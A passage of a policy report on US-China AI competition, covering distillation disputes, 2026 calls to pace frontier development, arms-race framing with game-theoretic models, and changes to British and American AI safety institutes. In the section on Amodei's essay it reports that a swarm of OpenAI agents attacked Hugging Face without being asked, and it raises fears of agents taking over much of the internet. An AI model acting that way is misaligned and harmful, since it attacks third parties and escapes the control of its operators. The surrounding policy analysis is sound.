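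Anthropic's records are decent evidence that copying took place, though outsiders can't inspect them. They are much weaker evidence of how much Chinese companies depend on copying, because a count of exchanges doesn't measure how much a model improved. Anthropic itself also credits the companies' talent and access to American chips. *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* points to better software and models that need less computing power.

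OpenAI's position is awkward because it has argued, on national security grounds, that copyright law should let it train on other people's work without permission, yet it objects when Chinese companies train on its outputs. The cases differ in one respect: a company that opens false accounts breaks terms it agreed to, though breaking a contract is not necessarily a crime. Anthropic wants Congress to clarify that distillation attacks are illegal, which suggests current law leaves some doubt. By May 2026 the White House science office had issued a memo on the problem and a House committee had unanimously approved a bill.

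### The calls to slow down in 2026

In July 2026, employees of AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter calling for international measures to control how fast developers build the most capable models. Researchers at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, think the United States could start alone. Their *How to pace the US frontier* argues that a domestic slowdown would also slow China, because Chinese companies would have less capable American models to draw on.

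Amodei made his call on 12 September. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he gave two reasons for it. First, AI systems were doing more and more of the work of building their successors, which could make progress too fast to control. Second, in July a swarm of OpenAI's agents (AI programs that carry out tasks on their own) had, without being asked, attacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over much of the internet.

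He proposed three steps:

1. Each leading developer gives outside evaluators the kind of access that employees have, so that they can check its safety practices. Anthropic committed to this at once.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with help from their governments where competition law stands in the way.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones "to the extent this is possible".

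Amodei promised that none of this would sacrifice "the United States' lead in AI". The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* reports that he also backed limits on chips and chipmaking equipment for China, and measures against distillation. This fits what Anthropic wrote in May. If a narrow lead makes safety harder, chip controls give American companies time to slow down by widening the lead.

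Altman replied that he agreed "we need to pace the frontier" and said that OpenAI would also let evaluators in. Elon Musk, who runs xAI, endorsed the essay too. ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026) reports that Zuckerberg, by contrast, implied that the industry didn't need a general slowdown and pointed out that Meta had delayed one of its own models.

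The Chinese state-backed newspaper *Global Times* called the essay a "Cold War playbook" whose real aim was to curb Chinese AI and keep China out of global governance. Chen, in *China state newspaper blasts Anthropics calls to slow AI*, also reports that Amodei told CBS News his "toughest dilemma" was what to do if China and other adversaries didn't slow down. Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, argues that Beijing won't accept a deal that puts it permanently in second place. If he is right, the lead that makes Amodei's plan acceptable in Washington is a serious obstacle to its third step. Salib proposes threatening to throttle trade to bring China to a mutual deal.

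Some American supporters of the race thought Amodei had conceded too much. UnHerd published Leavy's *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China* (2026), and Trump said he wanted to keep the American lead. In May, Anthropic had warned that fear of falling behind could make governments reluctant to regulate.

In November, Amodei kept to his position on China. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he proposed American legislation with speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement. He rejected a complete pause, partly because "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first", and he wanted talks with Beijing "while also holding the line on export controls".

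### Do the companies believe it?

Karpf (2026) points out in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Anthropic was winning the commercial race and preparing to go public when Amodei asked everyone to slow down. Karpf is willing to assume that Amodei's concern is genuine, but asks why the industry should be allowed to regulate itself.

The older lobbying looks more cynical. Companies cited China when lobbying against a privacy law and antitrust bills that they would have opposed anyway. Zuckerberg jogged in Tiananmen Square in 2016, while courting the Chinese government, and two years later he warned the Senate about Chinese competitors. Meredith Whittaker, a co-founder of the AI Now Institute, called the China story "a really convenient narrative" in remarks that the institute reposted in *The Phony Patriots of Silicon Valley*.

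However, a financial stake doesn't prove bad faith. Leopold Aschenbrenner launched a hedge fund shortly after publishing *Situational Awareness*, and the fund now manages more than $1.5 billion, according to Transformer, invested mainly in energy, chips and data centres. Anyone who sincerely expected the building boom he predicted would invest the same way a cynic would. People who think AGI is near are also more likely to found or join companies that try to build it, so the belief sometimes comes before the financial interest.

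A company's statements about China are better evidence of what it believes when acting on them costs it money. In September 2025, Anthropic stopped selling to companies under Chinese control, and one of its executives told the *Financial Times* that this would cost it hundreds of millions of dollars in revenue. Amodei's position has also been consistent since at least January 2025, so Anthropic's leaders probably mean what they say. Nvidia is harder to judge, because everything it recommends would also raise its sales.

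In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) agrees with Amodei that the United States can't simply stop while China continues, but finds his claim that a Chinese lead would be a grave danger "more asserted than demonstrated". He asks how a small advantage in models would turn into military domination, and why manufacturing, energy and alliances should count for so little.

Others accept the policy but object to the language. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz supports export controls, but in *On The Adolescence of Technology*, his response to an earlier Amodei essay, he doubts that an "aggressively adversarial framing" will lead to good outcomes. The policy adviser Lorenzo Falcucci makes a similar complaint about the September essay in a letter to the *Straits Times*, *Anthropic CEO's China framing may spook the West out of AI cooperation*. He cites a study in which negative descriptions of an adversary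 made the public more resistant to cooperating against common threats, though he concedes that the study didn't test the political leaders who would decide whether to cooperate.

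## Is the competition an arms race, and can calling it one make it so?

Security scholars usually judge whether states are in an arms race by how fast their military spending grows. By that test, there was no AI arms race in 2021. The budget the Pentagon requested in 2026 makes the label more plausible, at least on the American side. But many critics of the term worry more about its effects than its accuracy. They think officials who believe they are in a race may take steps that start one.

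### Military spending

Paul Scharre, an American defence analyst, tested the term in *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (2021). He used a definition that Michael Wallace published in 1979, which has four parts:

- Two or more states increase their military spending at abnormal rates at the same time.
- They do so because of the military competition between them, and not for domestic reasons.
- Their foreign and defence policies depend heavily on each other.
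- Their capabilities are roughly comparable.

Wallace put normal growth in military spending at 4 to 5% a year after inflation. In an arms race, it exceeds 10% and can reach 20 or 25%.

Scharre thought the United States and China arguably met the last two conditions, but that military spending on AI was far too small to count as an arms race. Bloomberg Government found $5 billion of AI research and development in the Pentagon's 2020 budget, about 0.7% of the total. Companies spent much more, but mostly not on weapons. In a later interview with Luisa Rodriguez, Scharre put AI's share at roughly 1% and described an "adoption competition" over which organisation's culture can make use of the technology. However, Wallace's definition is based on growth, and a small share can still grow fast.

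Scharre also objects that AI is not a weapon. He quotes Heather Roff's view that the arms race framing "misrepresents the competition going on among countries". He compares AI to electricity and expects its biggest long-term advantages to come from civilian uses. Britain and Germany industrialised early and more than doubled their output per person between 1830 and 1890, while Russia's rose by only 7%. Military power followed from economic growth. CEPA's *AI and Arms Races* adds that the leading AI companies aren't building weapons, and that there are so many statistics about AI that "an artful selection can present whatever story one wants".

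The 2026 figures are much larger. In April the Pentagon asked Congress for $1.5 trillion for the 2027 financial year, 42% more than for 2026, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Seeks $75 Billion for Drones in Record Budget Ask* (2026). The request included $54.6 billion for the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, an office that tests drones and similar systems. The office's 2026 budget was $225.9 million, so it would grow about 240-fold, to 3.6% of the whole request.

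A 42% rise would be far above Wallace's threshold, even after inflation. But DefenseScoop (2026) reports that $350 billion of the request depends on reconciliation, a procedure that lets a simple majority in the Senate pass budget measures. Without that money, the total would be only about 9% above the current year's. Most of the drone office's money also depends on reconciliation, according to Breaking Defense's *Pentagon officials broadly detail $55 billion drone plan under DAWG* (2026).

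The Pentagon's reasons also matter, because Wallace counted only growth that comes from the rivalry itself. The official who presented the budget said drone warfare was "rapidly reshaping the modern battlefield", which is at least as much a lesson from Ukraine as a response to China. Much of the money would also buy drones rather than AI. China announced a 7.2% increase in its defence budget for each of 2023, 2024 and 2025, though foreign analysts think it spends more than it announces. An American request of this size is consistent with an arms race but doesn't establish one, because an arms race requires two countries.

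Scharre thinks "security dilemma" describes the situation better than "arms race", and his main example is speed. If one country's weapons react faster because no person has to approve each step, its rivals may feel that they must remove human approval too. Every country could then have less control over its own forces without gaining an advantage. Automated trading has similarly contributed to sudden crashes in financial markets, but regulators there can halt trading for a few minutes, and no one has equivalent authority in a war.

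There is now good evidence of this pressure. *The Great AI Game* (2026), by Späth of the Austrian Institute for International Affairs, reports that the Pentagon's Maven system helped planners select more than 1,000 targets in Iran within 24 hours in February 2026. In earlier tests, 20 people using Maven matched a 2,000-person targeting cell from the 2003 Iraq war. Maven ran partly on Anthropic's model Claude, which weakens the point that leading AI companies don't build weapons. In Ukraine, more than 200 companies help make AI-powered drones. The Ukrainian government insists that a person confirms every strike, but Späth expects the need for speed to end that practice.

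### Is China racing to superintelligence?

When American officials talk about a race, they often mean a race to AGI or superintelligence. Defence budgets are little help in judging whether that race exists.

Späth calls the contest between the United States and China "genuinely first-past-the-post", because better models, more compute and more talent help decide which country dominates. He sees a different contest for other countries, which don't need to build the most capable models because open models have consistently caught up within months.

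That second observation makes the first harder to accept. If followers catch up within months, a lead brings lasting dominance only if the leader can do something decisive in that time. The gap looks small in some areas. For example, the finding on cyberattacks that the House committees cited in November 2026 implies a gap of about five months. Someone who expects AI to start improving itself very quickly will see that as a reason to hurry, while someone who expects steady progress will see it as a sign that neither country will stay ahead for long.

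Rendall and colleagues don't think China is clearly racing. They see neither the secrecy nor the technology controls that marked the nuclear arms race, and they find that Chinese leaders, at least in public, don't talk or act as if they were trying to reach superintelligence first. They doubt that even Washington has been consistent, since it repeatedly loosened its controls on chip exports and allowed Nvidia to ship its H200 chips to China under certain conditions.

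They also quote Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who concludes that the story of a Chinese race to superintelligence is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". He co-wrote *When the chips are down*, the study of technology companies' lobbying, so these judgments are not fully independent. A secret Chinese programme would also leave few public traces. The evidence therefore supports no stronger wording than Rendall and colleagues' "does not yet appear".

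They identify three dangers in a race to superintelligence. One is that the United States might lose.

A race could also lead to war. Military AI would leave leaders less time to think in a crisis, and a nuclear power that was falling behind might automate its launch decisions, for which the Soviet "dead hand" system is a precedent. AI is harder to count than missiles, so both sides could believe they would win. A state that expected its rival to gain a decisive lead might attack first, although Rendall and colleagues give two reasons to doubt this. Leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, and both countries have nuclear weapons. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) reviews studies of older arms races, which found that war was more likely after most of them, but not after nuclear buildups or races between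 bitter rivals.

Rendall and colleagues are most worried that people could lose control of AI. Developers in a race have less time to work out how to make a superintelligent system do what its designers intend, and their governments find it harder to cooperate on that research. A government might accept a double-digit chance of losing control because it considers defeat worse. In a 2023 survey, 40% of AI researchers thought there was at least an even chance that power-seeking AI would emerge by 2043.

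Leopold Aschenbrenner cited the same danger to argue for racing. He reasoned that if the United States had a comfortable lead, it could use part of that lead to work on safety. Rendall and colleagues reply that this plan assumes China wouldn't attack before the Americans succeeded, and that an American government would choose to use its lead that way. They see little sign that the Trump administration would.

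### How a description could start a race

In *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage*, Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2018) argued early on that race talk is itself dangerous. They considered the risks of the race story separately from those of an actual race, and warned that developers might neglect safety and that conflict might become more likely. They didn't claim that the rhetoric was empty, since companies were competing for a small number of researchers and China had announced that it wanted to lead. CNAS's *Killer Apps* (2019) similarly called the "AI arms race" narrative a mistaken view of the risks that creates significant new ones.

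Calling the competition an arms race could affect it in several ways, most simply by reducing trust. An official who constantly hears that China is racing will expect China to break or evade any limit and will see little point in accepting one.

Leaders also have to answer to people at home. Lawfare quotes Vice President Vance's warning that if Americans paused AI development to work on safety, they might end up "enslaved to P.R.C.-mediated A.I." A politician who has said that can't easily accept a pause later, even with good evidence that China would pause too. In the same article, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth reasons that military AI will be a race and "therefore speed wins", and concludes that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment".

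Secrecy makes the problem worse. A government that believes it is in a race will hide its work, and its rival then can't tell whether it has stopped a dangerous project or concealed it. To be safe, the rival will probably assume the project continues. This is one reason people who want agreements on AI care so much about inspection.

Leicht's *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy of AI Securitisation* (2025) describes how such framing can become self-fulfilling within one country. He uses "securitisation" more narrowly than the Copenhagen School, to mean the transfer of decisions about AI from civilian and commercial bodies to national security ones. He wrote a week after the release of *Superintelligence Strategy*, in which Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed that the great powers deter each other from building destabilising AI by threatening sabotage. Leicht objected that they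 and others treated a military takeover of AI policy as inevitable.

In his account, prominent people first predict that security agencies will soon take charge. Researchers and advocacy groups don't want to be left out, so they rewrite their proposals in the language of national security. Funders and officials then see a field full of security proposals and put money and staff into it. Eventually the prediction comes true, though nobody has properly debated whether it should.

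Many of the people who predict that the government will step in would benefit if it did. Established AI companies could build relationships with the government that new competitors couldn't match, and defence contractors could win long-term contracts. Safety advocates might find Republicans more willing to regulate a strategic weapon than a commercial product. Leicht also thinks some people make the prediction when they only mean that AI will be very important.

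Leicht listed evidence that the outcome was still open. Military AI contracts were a tiny part of the American defence budget. When Trump presented Stargate, a $500 billion private plan to build data centres for OpenAI, he talked almost entirely about civilian uses. The Chinese government treated AI companies much like carmakers, not like arms manufacturers. Private investors were already funding progress, so the American government had less reason to take over than it had with the atomic bomb.

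Some of that evidence is now out of date. Within about a year of the essay, the Pentagon was using a commercial model to choose targets and had asked for $54.6 billion for autonomous warfare. Leicht's mechanism would produce this, but it could also have happened simply because AI had become useful in war, a possibility he acknowledges. The timing fits both explanations, and events in Ukraine and Iran probably did more to persuade the Pentagon than essays about superintelligence.

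### When words can change the choice

A small example shows when talk of a race could start one. Suppose two countries each decide whether to hold back on a dangerous kind of AI or to race. The invented numbers show how well one country does under each combination of choices, with higher being better.

| | The other country holds back | The other country races |
|---|---|---|
| Hold back | 4 | 0 |
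| Race | 3 | 2 |

Both countries do best if both hold back. But a country that holds back alone gets nothing, so its choice depends on its trust, *p*, which is the probability it assigns to the other holding back. Holding back is worth 4*p* on average, and racing is worth 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or 2 + *p*, so holding back is better whenever *p* is above two thirds.

If a country's trust that its rival will hold back is 0.75, holding back is worth 3 and racing is worth 2.75, so the country holds back. If a year of speeches about a ruthless rival lowers that trust to 0.6, holding back is worth 2.4 and racing is worth 2.6, so the country races, even though neither the rival's plans nor the technology has changed. If the rival loses trust in the same way, both race and each gets 2 instead of 4. Each can then point to the other's behaviour as proof that it was right, although neither was racing when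 the speeches began.

Domestic pressure can have the same effect without a loss of trust. Suppose voters punish a leader who holds back, lowering the payoff from holding back by 0.5. Trust of 0.75 is then no longer enough, because holding back is worth only 2.5. The leader would need trust above five sixths.

Suppose instead that racing against a country that holds back is worth 5 rather than 3. Racing is then worth 2 + 3*p*, which is more than 4*p* at any level of trust, so both countries race even if each is certain that the other would hold back. Game theorists call this version a prisoner's dilemma and the earlier one a stag hunt. In the prisoner's dilemma, the countries would still race if they changed how they talk about each other's intentions. They would have to change the payoffs, for example through an agreement with penalties.

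So a critic of race language has to show that a lone racer would gain less than it would from shared restraint. The main reason to think so is that the technology is dangerous. Suppose winning alone is worth 5 if all goes well and 0 if the system causes a disaster. With a 15% chance of disaster, winning alone is worth 4.25 on average, and racing is still better whatever the rival does. Trust matters only if the chance of disaster exceeds 20%. But if a disaster is much worse than defeat, say −10, a 15% chance lowers the average value of winning alone to 2.75, and holding back becomes the better choice once trust exceeds about 0.62.

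Recent theoretical papers differ on the same points. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) assumes a 15% risk of catastrophe from racing to superintelligence. It also varies the winner's advantage from 0 (none) to 1 (the winner takes everything) and allows that uncontrolled AI could be worse than subordination to the rival. Its title refers to the possibility that self-interest could lead countries to a moratorium. *Racing to Ruin* (2026) models competing firms. When the risk of disaster is high relative to profits, each firm wants to stop if and only if its rivals stop, which is again a stag hunt. If the firms can't observe each other well, the model becomes a war of attrition, in which each waits for the others to quit.

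Katja Grace goes further in *AI as a Trojan horse race* (2026). She says the situation is not clearly an arms race because going fast is not clearly good, "even selfishly". A country might be better off holding back even when its rival races, and people who are racing as hard as they can may still be wrong about what they would gain by winning.

### What rivals know about each other

The example has only two choices, but developers can be more or less careful. *Racing to the precipice*, by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, models several teams trying to build the first powerful AI. Each team chooses how much to invest in safety, which slows it down. The team with the best combination of ability and speed always wins, and the less it has invested in safety, the more likely its system is to cause a disaster that harms everyone. Additional teams and greater hostility between them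 can increase the danger. More surprisingly, the danger also rises as the teams learn more about their own and each other's abilities.

Emery-Xu and colleagues made the model more realistic by adding luck. Each of two states has a research capability *x* and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 and 1. Its performance is *k* = *x* − *s*, and state 1 wins with probability

e^(*mk*₁) / (e^(*mk*₁) + e^(*mk*₂)).

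The decisiveness of the race is *m*. A state that is behind can still win by luck when *m* is low, but a small lead almost guarantees victory when *m* is high. The winner's system works safely with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. A state gets 1 if it wins safely, 0 after a disaster, and 1 − *η* if its rival wins safely, where *η* (eta) is enmity, or how much a state minds its rival's success.

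Suppose two equally capable states both set safety at 0.9, and one considers cutting it to 0.7. The table gives that state's average payoff.

| | Keep safety at 0.9 | Cut safety to 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| Low decisiveness (*m* = 1), full enmity (*η* = 1) | 0.45 | 0.38 |
| High decisiveness (*m* = 20), full enmity (*η* = 1) | 0.45 | 0.69 |
| High decisiveness (*m* = 20), moderate enmity (*η* = 0.4) | 0.72 | 0.70 |

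When luck matters a lot, cutting safety raises the state's chance of winning only from 50% to 55%, which isn't worth the extra risk. In a decisive race, where luck matters little, it raises the chance to 98%. A hostile state will then accept the risk, but a less hostile one won't, because it would rather see its rival succeed safely than risk a disaster.

The last row also shows that language can change the payoffs. Speeches about a rival can lower trust in its restraint, and they can also persuade leaders that the rival's success would be intolerable, which raises *η*. In the two-choice example, enough fear of the rival could turn a stag hunt into a prisoner's dilemma.

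Emery-Xu and colleagues find that information about a rival can have opposite effects. Two states that discover they are far apart in capability may both relax, since neither expects extra effort to change the result. If they discover they are nearly level, each has a strong reason to cut safety. Public knowledge of capabilities is more dangerous than private knowledge only when the race is highly decisive. Otherwise the calming effect is stronger. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman had assumed a perfectly decisive race, which explains why they were more pessimistic about information.

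It is hard to say whether decisiveness is high or low in AI. Emery-Xu and colleagues expect it to be high when a new technology is an iteration of an existing one, as larger versions of today's models would be. If superintelligence needs several unexpected discoveries, luck will matter more. Inspectors who report that two rivals are nearly level could therefore do harm if progress comes from larger models, but do good if it depends on unexpected discoveries.

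States can also race because they know too little about their rivals' progress. Emery-Xu and colleagues give the example of the atomic bomb, where the American government put speed ahead of safety partly because it didn't know how far Germany had got. Albert Einstein later said he would have done nothing for the bomb had he known that the Germans would fail.

Hostility also affects the state that is behind. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a model by Eoghan Stafford, Robert Trager and Allan Dafoe, a moderately hostile laggard does not use a risky technology unless it catches up with the leader. Emery-Xu and colleagues summarise the related result that a wider gap between the rivals lowers the risk when hostility is low and raises it when hostility is high. Whether a large American lead would make AI safer therefore depends on how much China would fear an American victory, and race rhetoric can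 increase that fear.

### What experiments show

There is little evidence on whether race language changes decisions about AI. The closest recent experiment studied how people behave in a race, not how the word "race" affects them. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, put participants into 172 pairs. Each round, participants chose between safe development, which moved them forward one step, and unsafe development, which moved them 1.5 steps and paid more immediately. Choosing the unsafe option more often raised their risk of a setback if they won or tied. The game lasted at least five rounds, and each round after that had a 20% chance of being the last.

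The researchers set the maximum chance of a setback at 10%, 60% or 90%. They had predicted that people would behave more safely when the risk was higher, but found no significant difference between the 60% and 90% groups. People's general attitudes to risk didn't predict their choices either.

The clearest other pattern in the data was that participants copied their opponents. After an opponent chose the unsafe option, the odds that a participant would choose it in the next round were about 1.8 to 1.9 times as high at the baseline of the fullest models. Participants who were behind also took more risks than those who were ahead, but the evidence for this was weaker. The difference was barely significant in one of the two fullest models (p = 0.048) and not significant in the other (p = 0.113).

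These results fit the idea that unsafe behaviour spreads from one competitor to another. But Fernández Domingos and Han found the patterns only after their main predictions had failed, so the patterns need further testing. Everyone in the experiment was in the same kind of race, so it can't show how people would have behaved if the race had been described differently. The setbacks also hurt only the person who took the risk, whereas an AI disaster could hurt everyone.

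In a 2004 experiment unrelated to AI, Varda Liberman, Steven Samuels and Lee Ross had people play a prisoner's dilemma under one of two names. About two thirds of those playing the "Community Game" cooperated at first, compared with about one third of those playing the "Wall Street Game". The payoffs were the same and favoured selfish play under both names. People can therefore respond to a name even when simple game theory predicts that it makes no difference, although the stakes in this experiment were small.

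Lorenzo Falcucci cited a study in which negative descriptions of an adversary hardened public opinion against cooperation. This study is closer to international politics and supports the argument about domestic pressure.

Wargames can put experienced people into more realistic situations. In Intelligence Rising, players act out possible futures of AI and can try almost any strategy. The facilitators' account, *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (2024), is mainly useful for showing how uncertain these futures look to the people who play through them. The facilitators themselves alternated between pessimism and optimism about the outcome. Their reflections don't measure the effect of framing, which would require giving similar groups the same scenario, describing it to some as a race and to others as a shared danger, and comparing how often each group held back.

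## What has the rivalry framing done to safety rules and safety institutes?

Officials' record on safety rules is a rough test of whether the rivalry framing changes their decisions. If the framing has a strong effect, we would expect governments that use it to weaken or abandon rules because of their rival.

The record since early 2025 is mixed. President Trump cancelled his predecessor's main order on AI, and the American and British governments both took the word "safety" out of the names of their AI institutes. Yet by May 2026 the American institute had agreements to test unreleased models from more companies than before.

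### The argument of "Mutually Assured Deregulation"

Gilad Abiri, a law professor at Peking University, makes a detailed case that the framing weakens regulation. In *Mutually Assured Deregulation* he names the belief behind it the "Regulation Sacrifice". People who hold it think that an extra month of speed is worth more to national security than any risk that oversight would reduce, so a country should win first and regulate later. His argument runs as follows:

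1. Officials and companies describe AI as a contest in which the leader is secure and everyone else is in danger.
2. Any rule that costs time then looks like help for the rival. Senator Ted Cruz said that the way to beat China was to "outrace them in innovation, not saddle AI developers with European-style regulations".
3. Lawmakers become reluctant to pass strict rules unless the rival accepts similar ones.
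4. Governments reason the same way about treaties. Each fears that a binding limit would hold it back more than its rival, so they agree only on principles.
5. Each country's relaxation gives the others a reason to relax, and all of them end up less safe.

Abiri's main domestic example is Trump's decision in January 2025 to rescind Biden's executive order. The White House called the order's "onerous" requirements a threat to American technological leadership. Abiri's main international example is the Bletchley Declaration, which governments including the US and China issued at the first AI safety summit, held in Britain in 2023. The only firm commitment he finds in it is to meet again. The G7 countries later set up a voluntary reporting scheme for developers of advanced models.

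He then tests three assumptions that must hold for the sacrifice to make sense. One is that a lead lasts. He cites Stanford's AI Index, which compares the best American and Chinese models. On Chatbot Arena, a ranking based on users' votes, the American model's advantage fell from 9.3% in January 2024 to 1.7% in February 2025. On MMLU, a test of general knowledge, the gap fell from 17.5 percentage points to 0.3 in about a year. But leading models were already close to the maximum score on MMLU, so a small gap there is weak evidence of a small gap on harder work. Even a short lead could matter if AI improves very quickly.

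A second assumption is that regulation slows companies down. Abiri replies that good regulation can speed them up, though his examples come mostly from other industries. American regulators' median review time for a new drug fell from 26.6 months to 9.9 after Congress reformed the process, starting in 1992. A British scheme that let financial firms test products under supervision cut authorisation times by 40%. But these figures compare faster approval with slower approval, and a company that currently needs no approval would still lose time if it had to apply. Abiri also cites a survey in which 57% of institutional investors named regulatory clarity as the main driver of growth, but the survey was about digital assets such as cryptocurrencies.

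Abiri reports that Baidu, a Chinese internet company, had to hold back its chatbot for about six months while regulators assessed its security. This is a good answer to Americans who think Chinese developers face no rules, but it also suggests that an approval process can delay a release by half a year. He adds that most leading Chinese models later got approval within weeks, once regulators had standardised the paperwork.

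He is most persuasive against the third assumption, that racing without safeguards makes a country more secure. He argues that deregulation leaves a country more exposed to cyberattacks and disinformation now, to AI-assisted biological weapons within a few years, and eventually to AI that nobody can control. Some of the rules he has in mind would hardly slow AI developers. For example, requiring companies that synthesise DNA to check their orders for dangerous sequences would protect Americans whatever China does.

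### Does the framing cause the deregulation?

Abiri shows that politicians and companies constantly use the race argument. He doesn't show that stricter rules would have passed without it.

In May 2025 the US House of Representatives approved a ten-year ban on state regulation of AI, and supporters warned that without it the country would lose the race to China. Although nearly everyone in Congress accepts that argument in general terms, the Senate removed the ban that July by 99 votes to 1.

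The evidence on China is thinner, as Abiri acknowledges, because scholars can't see Beijing's internal debates and have to infer motives from public statements and successive drafts. In July 2023 Chinese regulators dropped a licensing requirement from their draft rules on generative AI but kept mandatory security assessments, algorithm registration and strict content controls. They might have made the same change to help a young industry even without a rival.

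British ministers delayed a general AI bill. Abiri attributes the delay to worries that overly prescriptive rules would scare off investors, a motive any country could have.

His claim about international agreements also lacks a necessary comparison. Governments often begin with declarations when a technology is new, and in 2023 there were no agreed tests to write into a treaty. The G7 countries are allies, yet their scheme is also voluntary. Competition with China could explain that only indirectly, if each ally feared that binding rules would hold back its own companies.

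Abiri says the Regulation Sacrifice survives because it serves powerful interests: companies that want freedom from oversight and politicians who want simple stories. If so, people may sometimes cite the race to justify decisions they would have made anyway.

### The refusal in Paris

At the third global AI summit, in Paris in February 2025, China signed the declaration on inclusive and sustainable AI, but the United States and Britain refused to. Vice President Vance told the summit that the future of AI would not be won "by hand-wringing about safety", a remark quoted in Siddharth Yadav's commentary for ORF Middle East. Vance also warned that excessive regulation could kill the industry and cautioned other governments against partnering with authoritarian regimes.

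The American refusal fits Abiri's thesis well, although Vance aimed his complaint about regulation at Europe at least as much as at China. The British refusal fits less well. A government spokesperson said the text lacked practical clarity on global governance and didn't deal adequately with national security, which could mean Britain wanted a more demanding declaration. Neither refusal removed a safety rule, because the declaration wasn't binding.

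### The British institute

The British government set up its AI Safety Institute in November 2023 to explore "all the risks" of AI, including social harms, according to eWeek. On 14 February 2025, three days after the Paris summit, Technology Secretary Peter Kyle renamed it the AI Security Institute.

*Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, the UK government press release announcing the new name, also describes substantive changes to the institute's work. The institute would no longer focus on bias or freedom of speech. It gained a team to study, jointly with the Home Office (Britain's interior ministry), criminal misuse such as fraud and AI-made images of child abuse. It would also work with the defence ministry's science laboratory to assess the most capable models.

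Much of the rest of the change was in name only. Kyle said the institute's work "won't change", and its chair, Ian Hogarth, said it had focused on security from the start. Yadav describes safety as dealing with a system's own faults, such as bias or goals its designers didn't intend, and security as protecting it against outsiders who attack or misuse it. The British institute doesn't fit neatly into either category. Ten days after the renaming, Kyle told Parliament that risks could come "from the models themselves" as well as from malicious people (statement reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Monday 24th February 2025*, 2025). He also promised that the institute would test models wherever they came from.

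The AI Now Institute, in *AI Now Statement on the UK AI Safety Institute Transition* (2025), took the defence partnership as a sign that the government was turning towards using advanced AI in defence and national security. But Kyle's announcement doesn't mention China or any other country. He spoke of criminals and people who would use AI against democratic institutions. He framed AI as a security issue without much emphasis on rivalry, and the same press release advertised a deal with Anthropic to help the economy grow.

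### The American institute

The American institute changed more. Its first director, Elizabeth Kelly, left after Trump issued his January 2025 order on AI. That June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick turned the AI Safety Institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). He complained in the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025) that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security".

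Several of the tasks in the statement continue earlier work. CAISI would remain part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, sign voluntary agreements with developers, and test models for dangers in cybersecurity, biology and chemical weapons. Other tasks reflect the contest with China:

- assess the capabilities of "adversary AI systems" and the state of international competition
- look for backdoors and foreign influence in adversaries' models
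- resist "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology by foreign governments
- help to ensure American dominance of international AI standards

Lutnick also told the centre to focus on "demonstrable risks". The phrase fits risks that evaluators can already measure, such as a model's skill at hacking, better than a future loss of control.

In *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, Chris MacKenzie of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation welcomed the change as a continuation of the institute's core mission. CAISI's work over the next year partly supported his view. In May 2026 it announced agreements to test models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI before release, including in classified settings. It had already completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models, and developers often removed safeguards so that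 evaluators could see what a model was capable of. Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models* reports that OpenAI and Anthropic had renegotiated their older agreements, so all five companies it counts as major developers now gave the government early access.

National security gave CAISI a justification for testing that the Trump administration could accept. Security concerns may even have pushed the White House towards stronger measures. According to Tom's Hardware, Anthropic's Mythos model, which had an alarming ability to find and exploit software flaws, prompted officials to consider a mandatory review before release. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reports that the framework they finalised that August was voluntary and that they had still not published it by September.

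The centre was in trouble by then. In April the administration removed the centre's new director, Collin Burns, after four days, reportedly because he had worked at Anthropic, with which the administration was in dispute. His successor resigned within months. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story from November, reports that the centre had no permanent head, had stopped publishing its research, and received $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget. It had also been renamed again, as the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, because Trump had ordered federal agencies to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence".

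Two former officials told the Associated Press anonymously that the White House had asked the staff to report to it informally. In October, CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* relayed a report that three senior officials would move there and that a White House official blamed coordination problems with the Commerce Department. Some critics fear the White House will alter or mute the centre's findings to please the industry. Others think being closer to the president could bring the centre more money and attention.

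Securitisation can justify exceptional measures such as secrecy, and there are good reasons not to publish instructions for misusing a model. But Burns lost his job over a quarrel within the United States, and the centre's small budget does nothing to help the country understand Chinese AI. Officials who consistently followed the logic of rivalry would probably have given the centre more money.

### The international network

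In November 2024 the United States, Britain, Japan, the European Union and six other members founded the International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024), without China. They wrote in its mission statement that they wanted to start "a new phase of international cooperation on AI safety" and to help governments understand the risks of advanced systems.

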